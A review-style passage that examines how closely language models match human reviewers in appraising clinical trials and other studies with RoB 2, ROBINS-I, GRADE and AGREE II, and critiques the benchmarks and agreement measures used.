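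Huang and colleagues made the widest comparison, scoring models' domain ratings against published ones for 626 results from 201 trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 68% of the published ratings, Gemini 3 Flash 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61% and GPT-5.1 55%. Models with openly available weights ranged from 51% for DeepSeek V3.2 down to 35% for Qwen3 32B. When the researchers used code to derive the ratings from each model's answers to the signalling questions, the range across all models narrowed to between 51% and 71%. Much of the weaker models' deficit therefore came from errors in applying RoB 2's rules, which developers can have code do instead.

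Newer or stronger models didn't always do better. Claude 3 Opus hardly improved on Claude 2, and Nyrhi and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3, which doesn't reason step by step before answering, matched or outperformed o3.

The choice of trials and reviewers can matter as much as the tool or the model. GPT-5 used RoB 2 in two studies, but its kappa was 0.78 in Liang and colleagues' study and at most 0.40 in Nagao and Kawakita's. Even GPT-3.5, a much older model, reached 0.42 on Liang and colleagues' trials. All 97 of those trials came from one review, so a single team had applied one set of local rules to similar studies, which probably made its ratings easier to match. The review was also published in 2023, two years before GPT-5 was released, so the ratings may have been in its training data. A developer who saw only the 91% figure would expect far too much of GPT-5 on a varied set of trials.

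None of these teams had a model rate the same trials with two tools, so the effect of the tool remains unknown. To separate the effects, a study would need several models and at least two human teams to rate the same trials from the same documents, using both RoB 2 and a simpler tool.

Such a study would also need current models. The newest model that these tests scored against reviewers' ratings is Gemini 3.1 Pro, in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, and none of the tests covers a general-purpose model released in the second half of 2026. New models come out faster than studies are published. Gandhi and colleagues collected o3's ratings 14 months before their article appeared, and Lai and colleagues finished testing o3-mini 19 months before theirs. Some developers have trained models specifically for the task, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow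 to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*. The low kappas from 2025 are a poor guide to how well the latest general-purpose models perform, but the gains with GPT-5 are too uneven across samples to show that low agreement is no longer a problem.

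## Why do models and reviewers disagree?

A model may be stricter or more lenient than the reviewers, lack a document they had, rate the same trial differently on repeated runs, or misapply the tool's rules. The fix depends on the cause. A developer can supply a missing protocol or let code apply the rules, but neither fix helps if the model misjudges what matters in a trial.

### Strictness

In two tests of RoB 2, OpenAI's o3 found more bias than the reviewers did. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, o3 rated 34% of trials high risk, compared with 22% for the blinded panel and 12% for the original reviewers. It rated seven trials high that the original reviewers had rated low, and rated none low that they had rated high. The panel was also stricter than the original reviewers. If low counts as 0, "some concerns" as 1 and high as 2, the panel's average rating was 0.36 above the original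 reviewers', while o3's was 0.18 above the panel's, a difference that could be chance.

o3 was sometimes stricter than the panel about randomisation. It rated 17 trials as high risk overall, and in five of them randomisation was the only domain it rated high risk. The panel had chosen "some concerns" in all five. That is the usual RoB 2 rating when a report doesn't mention allocation concealment, so o3 may have treated missing information as evidence of a flaw in the trial.

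Nyrhi and colleagues' figures give mixed evidence that models over-flag bias when using RoB 2, although the paper describes all four of its models as doing so. Three raised concerns about at least 94% of the trials that reviewers had concerns about, but Gemini Flash 2.0 did so for only 47%. The published rates imply that reviewers rated 20 of the 100 trials at high risk of bias. o3 gave that rating to 29 trials, DeepSeek v3 to 26, Grok 3 to 13 and Gemini to two.

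o3 gives a high risk-of-bias rating to some trials that reviewers didn't rate high, but it also misses some that they did, so strictness alone can't explain the disagreement. It missed six of the 11 trials that Gandhi and colleagues' panel rated high, and nine of the 20 in Nyrhi and colleagues' sample. Making o3 more lenient would reduce the false alarms, but it would miss even more of these trials.

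Other models were more lenient than human reviewers. In Rose and colleagues' study of 75 trials, GPT-4o was more lenient than the Cochrane reviewers on 30 and stricter on seven. It was given only the methods sections, which seldom report how many participants dropped out, so it may have missed problems that the reviewers could see. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues report 18 cases in which either Claude 2 or the Cochrane reviewers rated the risk low and the other rated it high. Claude 2 gave the low rating in 16 of them. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, found that a customised ChatGPT gave slightly more low-risk ratings than people did.

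The prompt may explain part of the difference. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that o3 was strict mainly because they had told it to rely only on what the article reported. They suggest trying a prompt that tells the model to look up trial registrations, but didn't test one.

Strict ratings aren't always wrong. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro check rheumatology papers against STROBE, a checklist of what observational studies should report. The models and the senior experts tended to apply stricter standards than the junior reviewers, who were more willing to accept authors' statements. A developer who used only the junior reviewers as the reference standard would have counted some of the models' ratings as errors even though the senior experts agreed with them. But Gandhi and colleagues point out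 that excessive strictness could lower GRADE's certainty ratings and so weaken clinical recommendations.

### Missing protocols

A reviewer needs the trial's protocol or registration to judge selective reporting. Nyrhi and colleagues uploaded protocols when they had them and otherwise asked the models to find them. All four models failed to retrieve publicly available protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. The researchers used the ordinary web chat with no extra features switched on, so the failure may be due to the set-up rather than the models.

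To see how much this mattered, they ran a sensitivity analysis. Where no protocol was available, they replaced the model's rating for selective reporting with the reviewers' and recalculated the overall rating. Kappa for selective reporting rose to as high as 0.95 for o3 and 0.96 for DeepSeek v3.

The method guaranteed much of that rise. Suppose a model matches reviewers on half of 100 trials, and 60 of the trials have no protocol. If researchers copy the reviewers' ratings into those 60, agreement there becomes 100%. If the model still matches half of the other 40, total agreement rises from 50% to 80%, even though the model's own ratings haven't changed. The result does suggest that few disagreements about selective reporting remained after the replacements, but it doesn't show how the models would have rated the trials if they had read the protocols.

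The effect on the overall rating is more informative, and it was small. Kappa went from 0.06 to 0.05 for o3 and from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek v3. Correcting one domain doesn't change the overall rating if the model has equally serious concerns about another. Nyrhi and colleagues conclude that the models' strictness contributed more to the disagreement than the missing protocols did.

Two other studies support this conclusion. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 a protocol or registry entry for most trials, yet selective reporting was the domain on which it agreed least with Cochrane (kappa 0.10). Claude sometimes didn't use a protocol it had, or didn't account for the fact that none existed. It received only condensed versions, because the full documents were often longer than the article, and the condensing may have removed the relevant details. o3 seems not to have checked registries,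 but it agreed with Gandhi and colleagues' panel on selective reporting (0.37) at least as well as the original reviewers did (0.22).

Models also overlook or misread information in the article itself. Claude 2 sometimes reported a different percentage of missing data than the Cochrane reviewers did. It assumed that allocation was concealed when the reviewers had found no information about it, and it assumed that assessors were blinded when the reviewers had noted that the assessors knew the treatment. Supplying more documents wouldn't correct these errors.

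### Inconsistent ratings

A model may give a different rating when an assessment is repeated. Nyrhi and colleagues had a second researcher repeat every assessment from a new account. With RoB 2, kappa between a model's first and second ratings was 0.34 for DeepSeek v3, 0.48 for o3, and 0.52 for Gemini and Grok. With RoB 1, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.71. In Rose and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave the same overall RoB 1 rating both times for 75% of trials (kappa 0.62).

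Different people can be about as consistent with one another as a model is with itself. Gandhi and colleagues' panel reached a kappa of 0.56 on the overall RoB 2 rating before discussing their ratings. However, that figure counts near misses as partial agreement, unlike Nyrhi and colleagues' figures.

Inconsistency explains only some of the disagreement with reviewers. o3's agreement with its own earlier ratings was 0.48, but its agreement with the reviewers was 0.06, so it repeated many of the judgements that differed from theirs. Taking the most common of several ratings would make its ratings more consistent without bringing them much closer to the reviewers'.

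Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tested whether Claude 2 agreed less with Cochrane on trials where its repeated ratings varied. Its three ratings per trial differed for 32 of the 100 trials, even at its lowest randomness setting, but it agreed with Cochrane about as well on those 32 as on the other 68. At least for this model, reviewers therefore can't rely on checking only the trials where its ratings vary.

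### Easy and hard domains

The table compares agreement by domain in three studies. The first two columns of figures come from Gandhi and colleagues, the third from *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, and the last from Huang and colleagues.

| Domain | o3 and panel (κ) | Original reviewers and panel (κ) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and new reviewers | Gemini 3.1 Pro and published ratings |
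|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 | 85% | 71% |
| Deviations from the intended interventions | 0.03 | 0.25 | 65% | 56% |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 84% | 60% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 | 76% | 84% |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.37 | 0.22 | 94% | 69% |

Models usually agree with reviewers most on the randomisation domain, as measured by kappa. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.54 for randomisation in Rose and colleagues' study, far above its kappa for the overall rating, and Claude 3 Opus had the same score for randomisation in Eisele-Metzger and colleagues' follow-up test. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, cites a test of GPT-4o on 100 trials in which kappa was 0.31 for randomisation and agreement was poor or absent in the other domains. Claude 2 was an exception, with its highest kappa (0.31) on missing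 data.

"Deviations from the intended interventions" is the hardest domain for all three models in the table. o3 raised concerns about it in 17 trials and the panel in 10, but only four trials were flagged by both, and chance alone would produce three or four. Minozzi's four human raters also agreed least on this domain.

Under the Cochrane handbook, reviewers assessing the effect of assignment in this domain count a deviation only if it was caused by the trial setting, departs from the protocol, and influences the outcome. Stopping a drug because of side effects usually doesn't count. Trial reports often don't explain why patients changed treatment, so the rater has to judge what probably happened.

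Lack of blinding makes such deviations possible but doesn't show that they occurred. Claude 2 rated some unblinded trials "some concerns", while the Cochrane reviewers thought deviations unlikely and rated the same trials "low" risk. Review teams also disagree with each other on this point, as Crocker's and D'Souza's did.

### Following the tool's rules

A model can answer RoB 2's questions well and still derive the wrong rating from its answers. Huang and colleagues built LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark published in September 2026, to detect this. For each trial result, ten models answered all 22 signalling questions and rated each domain. In a separate step, they turned the domain ratings into an overall rating. The benchmark then checks whether these outputs are consistent with one another:

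- **Conditional questions.** Ten of the questions apply only after certain earlier answers. A model should answer "not applicable" if, and only if, the question doesn't apply. The score is the share of these questions it handles correctly.
- **Domain ratings.** Code derives a rating from the model's answers. The score is the share of domains in which the model's own rating is the same.
- **Overall rating.** The score is the share of results for which the model's overall rating equals its worst domain rating.

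A result is consistent throughout only if the model passes every check. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy rose, in percentage points, when code derived the domain ratings from the model's answers. Accuracy is the share of domain ratings that matched the published ones.

| Model | Conditional questions | Domain ratings | Overall rating | Consistent throughout | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
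| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 29.9% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 18.9% | 0.4 |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.0% | 72.6% | 99.3% | 11.6% | Not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.4% | 99.4% | 1.4% | 23.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0% | 61.5% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 20.1 |
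| Baichuan M2 | 85.9% | 56.9% | 99.8% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 0% | 20.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 98.88% of conditional questions correctly but was consistent throughout for only 45.13% of results. Huang and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" compounding of errors. Small error rates do add up, since ten questions at 98.88% each give 0.9888¹⁰, or about 0.89. But most of the fall comes later, when the model rates the domains. Its consistency rates for the five domains, in RoB 2's order, multiply to:

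0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 ≈ 0.47

The 0.585 is for deviations from the intended interventions. If Gemini had been perfectly consistent in that domain and no better in the others, the product would be 0.81. That one difficult domain therefore lowers the product far more than the small errors in the other domains combined.

Some of these inconsistencies may come from the prompts rather than the model. The prompts that Huang and colleagues print explain how to answer the questions but leave out the decision maps that turn answers into ratings. If the models never received the maps, the benchmark tested recall of Cochrane's rules from training rather than the ability to follow rules supplied in the prompt.

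The benchmark's rule for the most difficult domain is also questionable. In a printed example, Gemini 3.1 Pro assessed an unblinded trial and answered that participants and staff knew the treatment, that the trial setting caused no deviations, and that the analysis was appropriate. It then rated the risk low. Huang and colleagues count this as an error and say those answers lead to "some concerns", but in Cochrane's decision map they lead to a low rating. If the scoring code contains the same mistake, the benchmark penalises correct ratings for many unblinded trials. For seven of the eight models tested, the code-derived ratings for this domain matched the published ones better than the models' direct ratings did, which is some evidence that the code doesn't contain the mistake. However, reviewers who routinely give unblinded trials "some concerns" would produce the same pattern.

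The check on overall ratings has a clearer flaw, because it omits RoB 2's exception that allows a high overall rating when several domains have "some concerns". In another printed example, Gemini rated four domains "some concerns" and one low, then rated the overall result high. Huang and colleagues call this a "severe violation", although the exception can justify it. The benchmark also counts it as an error when a model overrides a proposed domain rating, even if a reviewer could justify the same override.

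Even perfect consistency wouldn't make a model accurate. A model that described every trial as flawless, skipped the questions that didn't apply and rated everything as having a low risk of bias would score 100% on all these measures. Comparing a model's ratings with published ones is therefore more useful to developers. Enforcing the rules in code raised accuracy by 20 points or more for three weaker models but by at most five for the leading ones.

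The paper's own error counts cast doubt on these gains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model was right and the code-derived rating wrong on 635 domain ratings, while the reverse was true on only 170. By those counts, code would have lowered accuracy by about 17 points instead of raising it by 2.9. For Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Maverick, the error counts also show gains, but of only seven and five points. Code still guarantees that a rating follows from the answers, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain for the strongest models.

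### Right ratings without the right text

A second part of LogiMed-RoB tests whether models base their ratings on the relevant text. It uses 1,048 RoB 1 ratings from 659 trials, for which reviewers had quoted supporting sentences. A model receives a numbered list of sentences from the article, chooses those that bear on the question, and gives a rating. The overlap between the model's choice and the reviewers' is the number of sentences both chose divided by the number either chose, and an overlap of at least 0.8 counts as a match.

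Huang and colleagues call a correct rating with an overlap below 0.8 a "blind guess". These made up 32% to 48% of all ratings, depending on the model. When the overlap was at least 0.8, models still gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases.

The term "blind guess" is too strong for many of these ratings. If the reviewers quoted one sentence and the model chose that sentence plus another, the overlap is only 0.5, so a correct rating counts as a guess. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 46.5% with a cutoff of 0.9 to 3.1% with a cutoff of 0.1, so nearly all of its correct ratings had some overlap with the reviewers' quotations.

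The reviewers' sentences aren't always the best evidence either. In the paper's example of a blind guess, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the risk from missing data as low. It cited one sentence reporting that the trialists had imputed missing data and another describing which participants they analysed. The reviewers' sentence gives only the number of patients the trialists planned to recruit. Quoted sentences can also leave out context that a rater needs. When the researchers showed one model only the reviewers' sentences, its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 61.4%.

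A model can also be right by giving the most common rating. Judging from the accuracy figures, 751 of the 1,048 ratings were low risk. A program that always answered "low" would be right 72% of the time, more often than the model the researchers used for this comparison. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned which ratings are common from one that has memorized the ratings of particular trials.

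### Have models seen the answers before?

Cochrane publishes its ratings, so they may be in models' training data. This could raise agreement on trials whose ratings a model has memorized, which would hide disagreements rather than explain them. Most of LogiMed-RoB's RoB 2 ratings come from the Cochrane Library, and its RoB 1 ratings come from two existing public datasets.

Rose and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have done better on randomisation than on the overall rating because it had memorised ratings from Cochrane reviews. These reviews state the randomisation rating clearly, but RoB 1 has no standard overall rating to memorise. Randomisation is also easier to judge, and this simpler explanation fits the result equally well.

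Gandhi and colleagues argue that o3 wasn't repeating ratings from its training data, because it agreed so little with the original reviewers. This low agreement is good evidence that o3 hadn't memorised most of the ratings, but it could have memorised a few. Claude 2 probably relied little on memory too. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried a short prompt that was more open to recall than their main one, and it didn't clearly improve agreement. The risk of recall is greater where agreement is very high, as in Liang's test of GPT-5 on a review published two years before the model.

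Researchers could test whether a model has memorized published ratings by comparing its ratings of trials that reviewers rated before and after its training data ended. They could also edit a report, for example by deleting the sentence about concealment, and check whether the model's rating changes. The rating should change if the model is using the report, but might not if it is repeating a memorized rating.

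### When experts re-judge the disagreements

Agreement scores count every disagreement against the model, even if the human rating was wrong. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, criticises Eisele-Metzger and colleagues for using Cochrane ratings as the reference standard when human raters agree so poorly. Eisele-Metzger's team had partly addressed this problem by re-judging the most serious disagreements, and they never sided with Claude 2.

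A newer model, GPT-5-mini, did better in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*. Its ratings and those of human reviewers pointed in opposite directions in 85 of 1,007 cases. An expert who reassessed these cases after reading both justifications agreed with the human rating in 40 (47%), agreed with GPT-5-mini in 26 (31%), and chose something in between in 19 (22%).

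The model was right in almost a third of the disagreements that a standard agreement score would have counted as its errors. These were environmental studies, so the share may differ for drug trials. The result also depends on the judgment of one expert, who could have been swayed by a fluent justification. A stronger test would have several experts rate each study before they read either justification.

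## Can models appraise other studies and whole bodies of evidence?

Reviewers often have no randomised trials to appraise. When they do, rating each trial is only one step towards judging the evidence as a whole. Researchers have tested models less often on appraising other kinds of study, or on judging a whole body of evidence, than on rating randomised trials.

### Studies without randomisation

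ROBINS-I is harder to apply than RoB 2 because the reviewer has to compare the study with an ideal trial that nobody ran. Suppose a clinic's records show that patients who took the migraine tablet had fewer attacks than patients who didn't. The reviewer first describes who could have joined the ideal trial, what each group would have taken and when follow-up would have started. If the records include people who had already been taking the tablet for months, the people it didn't help have probably stopped, so the remaining users look better than new users would.

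The reviewer also has to name the important confounding factors, such as migraine severity and which drugs had already failed. An article reports the factors that the investigators adjusted for, but the reviewer needs to know something about migraine to notice one they left out.

*Comparison of three large language models' ability to assess the risk of bias* (Saadi, Fleti and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Fast and GPT-5.2 Instant on 171 non-randomised studies. Two human teams had already rated the studies independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the teams' domain ratings agreed. Each model rated every study twice, and the researchers compared its rating with the human one only if the model gave the same rating both times.

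GPT's ratings matched the reviewers' for 62.8% of studies on measurement of the outcome and 57.8% on classification of the treatments, but only 14.3% on selection of participants and 23.0% overall. Random choice among the tool's four ratings would match 25% on average. Gemini did best, with 79.6% on deviations from the intended interventions and 73.9% on measurement, but only 40.0% overall. Claude gave the same rating on both runs for 79.5% to 98.0% of studies, depending on the domain, but matched the reviewers on only 14.4% to 68.5%, so running it several times and taking the most common rating would help little.

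The paper also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.67 for Gemini's overall ratings. AC1 can't be higher than the raw agreement, which was 40%, so this figure probably includes partial credit for near misses.

Noise in the human ratings is less likely to explain the models' poor results here than it was for RoB 2, because two teams had independently reached the same ratings. The choice of models may matter more, since GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast are quick versions, and GPT-5 did much worse on RoB 2 when Liang and colleagues limited its reasoning. Saadi and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models can't yet perform ROBINS-I assessments reliably.

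Models score much higher with simpler tools. The Newcastle-Ottawa Scale is an older checklist for assessing, among other things, cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot-v1-128k on 30 cohort studies, using a modified version of the scale with eight questions. Between 81% and 83% of the models' answers were correct.

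Some of the improvement over ROBINS-I comes from the scoring. Xia and colleagues merged four possible answers into low and high risk, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. The three experts who set the correct answers also saw the models' ratings before deciding on their own, which may have brought the correct answers closer to the models' ratings.

The models had similar overall accuracy but also made different errors. GPT-4o found 55% of the problems that the experts saw in how studies selected their populations, while Moonshot found 92%. GPT-4o found 45% of the problems in how studies assessed prognostic factors, and Moonshot found 90%, but Moonshot also flagged a quarter of the studies that the experts considered sound on that item, while GPT-4o flagged none. Reviewers who chose a model by its overall accuracy would not know whether it was lenient or strict.

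Other tests suggest that models do better when an appraisal tool clearly defines what each answer requires. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* (2025) compared GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 with human raters on four tools and found very high agreement on PEDro and CASP, which have well-defined criteria. The pattern also holds for tools that appraise systematic reviews. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* (2025), a fine-tuned model was more than 80% accurate on every item of a yes-or-no tool. Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*, tested four chatbots on two tools that require more judgement. The best accuracy was 70% with AMSTAR 2 and 58% with ROBIS.

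High agreement on a simple tool shows that a model can apply that tool, but the tool may still miss the biases that matter. For example, a model can correctly report that a study adjusted for age and sex without noticing that the investigators needed to adjust for the severity of the illness.

### Studies of environmental chemicals

Reviewers of environmental research rarely have trials to appraise, because researchers can't randomise people to a pollutant. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini appraised 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It used the Navigation Guide, a tool whose four main ratings for risk of bias are low, probably low, probably high and high. Two reviewers had already rated every study in eight domains and marked the passages they relied on. The model received those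 passages along with the tool's guidance, so it didn't have to find the evidence itself.

GPT-5-mini matched the reviewers' consensus rating 64.5% of the time, and 91.9% of the time when ratings were grouped as low or high. The two reviewers matched each other 81.2% of the time on exact ratings and 97.5% on grouped ones.

The 91.9% is less impressive than it sounds because 924 of the 1,007 consensus ratings were low, 58 were probably low and only 25 were probably high. A program that always answered "low" would have matched 91.8% of them exactly, and 97.5% if "low" and "probably low" were grouped together. The 25 "probably high" ratings are a better test of whether the model can detect problems. It put 15 of them on the high side, along with about 75 that the reviewers had placed on the low side.

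Some of those 75 were probably real problems, because the expert who re-judged the 85 disagreements chose a rating on the same side of the scale as the model's in 38 of them.

The model was stricter than the reviewers in 32.6% of cases and more lenient in 2.9%. Missing information was a common reason, as it was for o3 on RoB 2. In the domain on selective reporting, GPT-5-mini's disagreements with the reviewers were usually by a single step. In 52 of those 54 cases, it had marked the study down for lacking a protocol written in advance. Observational studies seldom have a published protocol, so a model that requires one will mark down almost all of them.

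Selection bias was the hardest domain (28.1% exact agreement) and outcome assessment the easiest (90.5%), the same order as for GPT-5.2 with ROBINS-I. Raters can read in a report how the investigators measured an outcome, but they often have to infer who is missing from the study and why. Exact agreement rose to 74.4% when GPT-5-mini chose its own passages from the full articles, so finding the relevant text was not the main difficulty.

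### Rating the certainty of evidence

Code can do much of the assessment for some of GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty, but very little for others.

Judging imprecision takes more than arithmetic, because the result depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. For the three sound migraine trials, the confidence interval runs from 111 fewer people with weekly migraine per 1,000 to 21 more. If the reviewers ask whether the tablet works at all, they lower the certainty because the interval includes no effect. But patients might accept a daily tablet only if it spared at least 120 people in 1,000. The whole interval falls short of that threshold, so the interval alone would give high certainty that the benefit is too small to matter.

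Code can assess inconsistency by computing I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies is not due to chance. A high I² may not matter, though, if every study found a worthwhile benefit. Any errors in rating the risk of bias of single studies carry over to the rating of the whole body of evidence.

Indirectness and publication bias need the most judgement. A model can report that the trials enrolled adults and the review question is about teenagers, but deciding whether this matters takes clinical knowledge. It can also search registries for completed trials without results, but reviewers would still have to judge whether the missing results would change the estimate.

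Attempts to automate GRADE are older than today's models. In *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (2015), people made the judgements by answering a checklist, and a statistical network combined their answers into a rating. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 47 studies, reports that agreement with experts reached a kappa of 0.69.

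EvidenceGRADEr replaced the checklist with machine learning. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) trained it on 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews. They measured its performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted problems that were real with the share of real problems it found. It scored 0.78 for risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for the other three reasons for downgrading evidence, largely because reviewers cite them much less often.

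Even the 0.78 is weak, because reviewers had lowered the rating for risk of bias in about 60% of cases, so a program that always predicted a problem would score about 0.75. Some of EvidenceGRADEr's inputs, such as the review's conclusions, wouldn't exist yet when a team is grading its evidence.

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested URSE, a tool that applies an adapted version of GRADE, on 115 Cochrane reviews. Its ratings matched the human ones 63.2% of the time (kappa 0.44). Two reviewers rating other evidence reached the same kappa in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*. URSE was 73% accurate on risk of bias, 90% on I², 97% on imprecision (judged by the number of participants) and 98% on the review's own methods. If those errors were independent, URSE would get all four right 62% of the time, close to its overall agreement rate, and most of its disagreement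 with the human ratings would come from risk of bias.

The system with the highest agreement left the hardest judgements to people. In *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) wrote decision rules for three of the five reasons and applied them to 374 comparisons between treatments. The table shows their results beside those of the other two systems, but the columns can't be compared directly because the measures differ.

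| Reason for lowering certainty | EvidenceGRADEr (F1) | URSE (accuracy) | Kamso and colleagues (agreement where there were several studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.78 | 73% | 99–100% |
| Imprecision | 0.75 | 97% (participants only) | No rule |
| Inconsistency | 0.3–0.4 | 90% (I² only) | 99–100% |
| Indirectness | 0.3–0.4 | Not reported | 99–100%, from people's ratings of each study |
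| Publication bias | 0.3–0.4 | Not reported | No rule |

Kamso and colleagues' rules gave the same overall rating as the reviewers for all 292 comparisons based on a single study, where inconsistency can't arise, and for 96% of the rest. But the reviewers had supplied the risk-of-bias and indirectness ratings for each study. They also saw the suggested overall rating before they confirmed or changed it, which makes agreement more likely. Reviewers rarely objected to the rules' ratings, but the result doesn't show whether they would have reached the same ratings without seeing the suggestions.

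GRADE's developers have chosen a similar division of labour. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool in development. Its first version runs on decision rules with human oversight, and the developers plan to add generative AI later. In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), Guyatt, whose group is building a separate tool, lists what the reviewer must still specify, including the source of the baseline risk, the smallest important difference for every outcome, the statistical model, and the point at which high-risk studies dominate the evidence. He wants the AI system to justify its key decisions so that a person can check them.

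### From evidence to recommendations

Guyatt considers recommendations well beyond current models, because they also depend on values, costs, feasibility and equity. In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) had GPT-5.1 write recommendations. A parastomal hernia is a bulge beside a stoma, the opening that surgeons make in the abdomen to divert the bowel. The researchers gave the model 52 clinical papers chosen to match those behind a 2017 European guideline, along with papers on GRADE and AGREE II, a tool for appraising guidelines. For each of the guideline's nine questions, the model summarised the evidence, rated its certainty and made a recommendation. It could also decline to recommend anything.

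GPT-5.1's recommendations fully matched the European panel's on four questions, and on a fifth except for one type of mesh. For example, both strongly recommended a preventive synthetic mesh for patients receiving a permanent colostomy. This agreement is weak evidence of skill, because the model was also given the 2017 guideline, with an instruction not to simply copy its conclusions. The differences on the other four questions are more informative. The panel had mostly stayed neutral on those because the evidence was so poor.

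| Question | European panel (2017) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Watchful waiting when symptoms are few | No recommendation | Weak recommendation for it |
| Laparoscopic or open surgery | No recommendation | Weak recommendation to consider laparoscopy in suitable patients |
| Mesh position in open repair | No recommendation | Suggests placing synthetic mesh behind or beneath the muscle; strong recommendation against one collagen technique |
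| Mesh material | No specific recommendation | Prefers synthetic mesh and discourages routine use of biologic mesh |

The model also tended to rate the certainty of the evidence on diagnosis as low where the panel had often called it very low.

Śmietański and colleagues say the model arguably overstepped GRADE by turning such weak evidence into guidance. This is debatable for the weak recommendations, because GRADE allows conditional recommendations on very low certainty evidence, and a surgeon has to decide how to manage the patient even without a panel's advice. The model's stated rationale for watchful waiting was that many of these hernias never cause trouble, while repairs often fail. A panel might still prefer to make no recommendation, because readers may take any recommendation in a guideline as settled advice.

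The strong recommendation is harder to defend because it rests on one long-term series of patients in which the collagen repair often failed, and GRADE generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. A cautious panel could have made a conditional recommendation against the technique instead.

The study used one model and one conversation, so another run might have produced different advice. Two of its authors judged how well the recommendations matched the panel's. The instruction to formulate recommendations may also have encouraged the model to make them, though it stayed neutral, as the panel had, on where to route the bowel when creating a stoma.

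Developers are now connecting these steps. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for studies, extract data, appraise the evidence with GRADE and draft recommendations alongside human experts. Altammami and colleagues reviewed studies up to the end of 2025 and found no validated system that linked all the stages in a working guideline programme.

### Scoring guidelines

Appraisers use AGREE II to score how well a guideline's developers did their work, for example whether they consulted patients and searched the evidence systematically. In *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool* (2025), Wang, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o score 28 guidelines on therapeutic drug monitoring (adjusting doses according to drug levels in the body). It scored each guideline four times. Each scoring took about three minutes, whereas a trained appraiser needs about an hour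 and a half.

GPT-4o's scores were 12.5 percentage points higher than people's on average. The gap was 22.3 points for the involvement of stakeholders and almost zero for clarity of presentation. The model scored good guidelines higher than people did but poor ones lower. The gap also varied widely from score to score, with 95% of differences expected to fall between 30.6 points below the human score and 55.5 above, so subtracting 12.5 points from every score would not correct them.

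Altammami and colleagues describe a second test, in which GPT-4o scored 54 documents on day surgery between 22 and 60 points higher than people did, depending on the domain. They report that models tended to credit guidelines with involving stakeholders even when the details were missing.

With RoB 2, o3 did the opposite and often treated missing details as a flaw. The wording of the tools may explain some of the difference. AGREE II awards points for good practice, so a passing mention can earn credit, while RoB 2 focuses on what could have gone wrong. The choice of model may also matter, since GPT-4o was also more lenient than Cochrane's reviewers in Rose and colleagues' test of RoB 1. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having GPT-4o and o3 each apply both AGREE II and RoB 2.

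## Do models weigh evidence quality when answering medical questions?

To answer well when someone asks whether a migraine tablet works, a model has to appraise the trials and let that appraisal change its answer, even though the person hasn't asked for a risk-of-bias assessment. A model that can complete a RoB 2 or GRADE form on request may still answer ordinary questions as if all published trials were equally sound, so its ordinary answers need to be tested separately.

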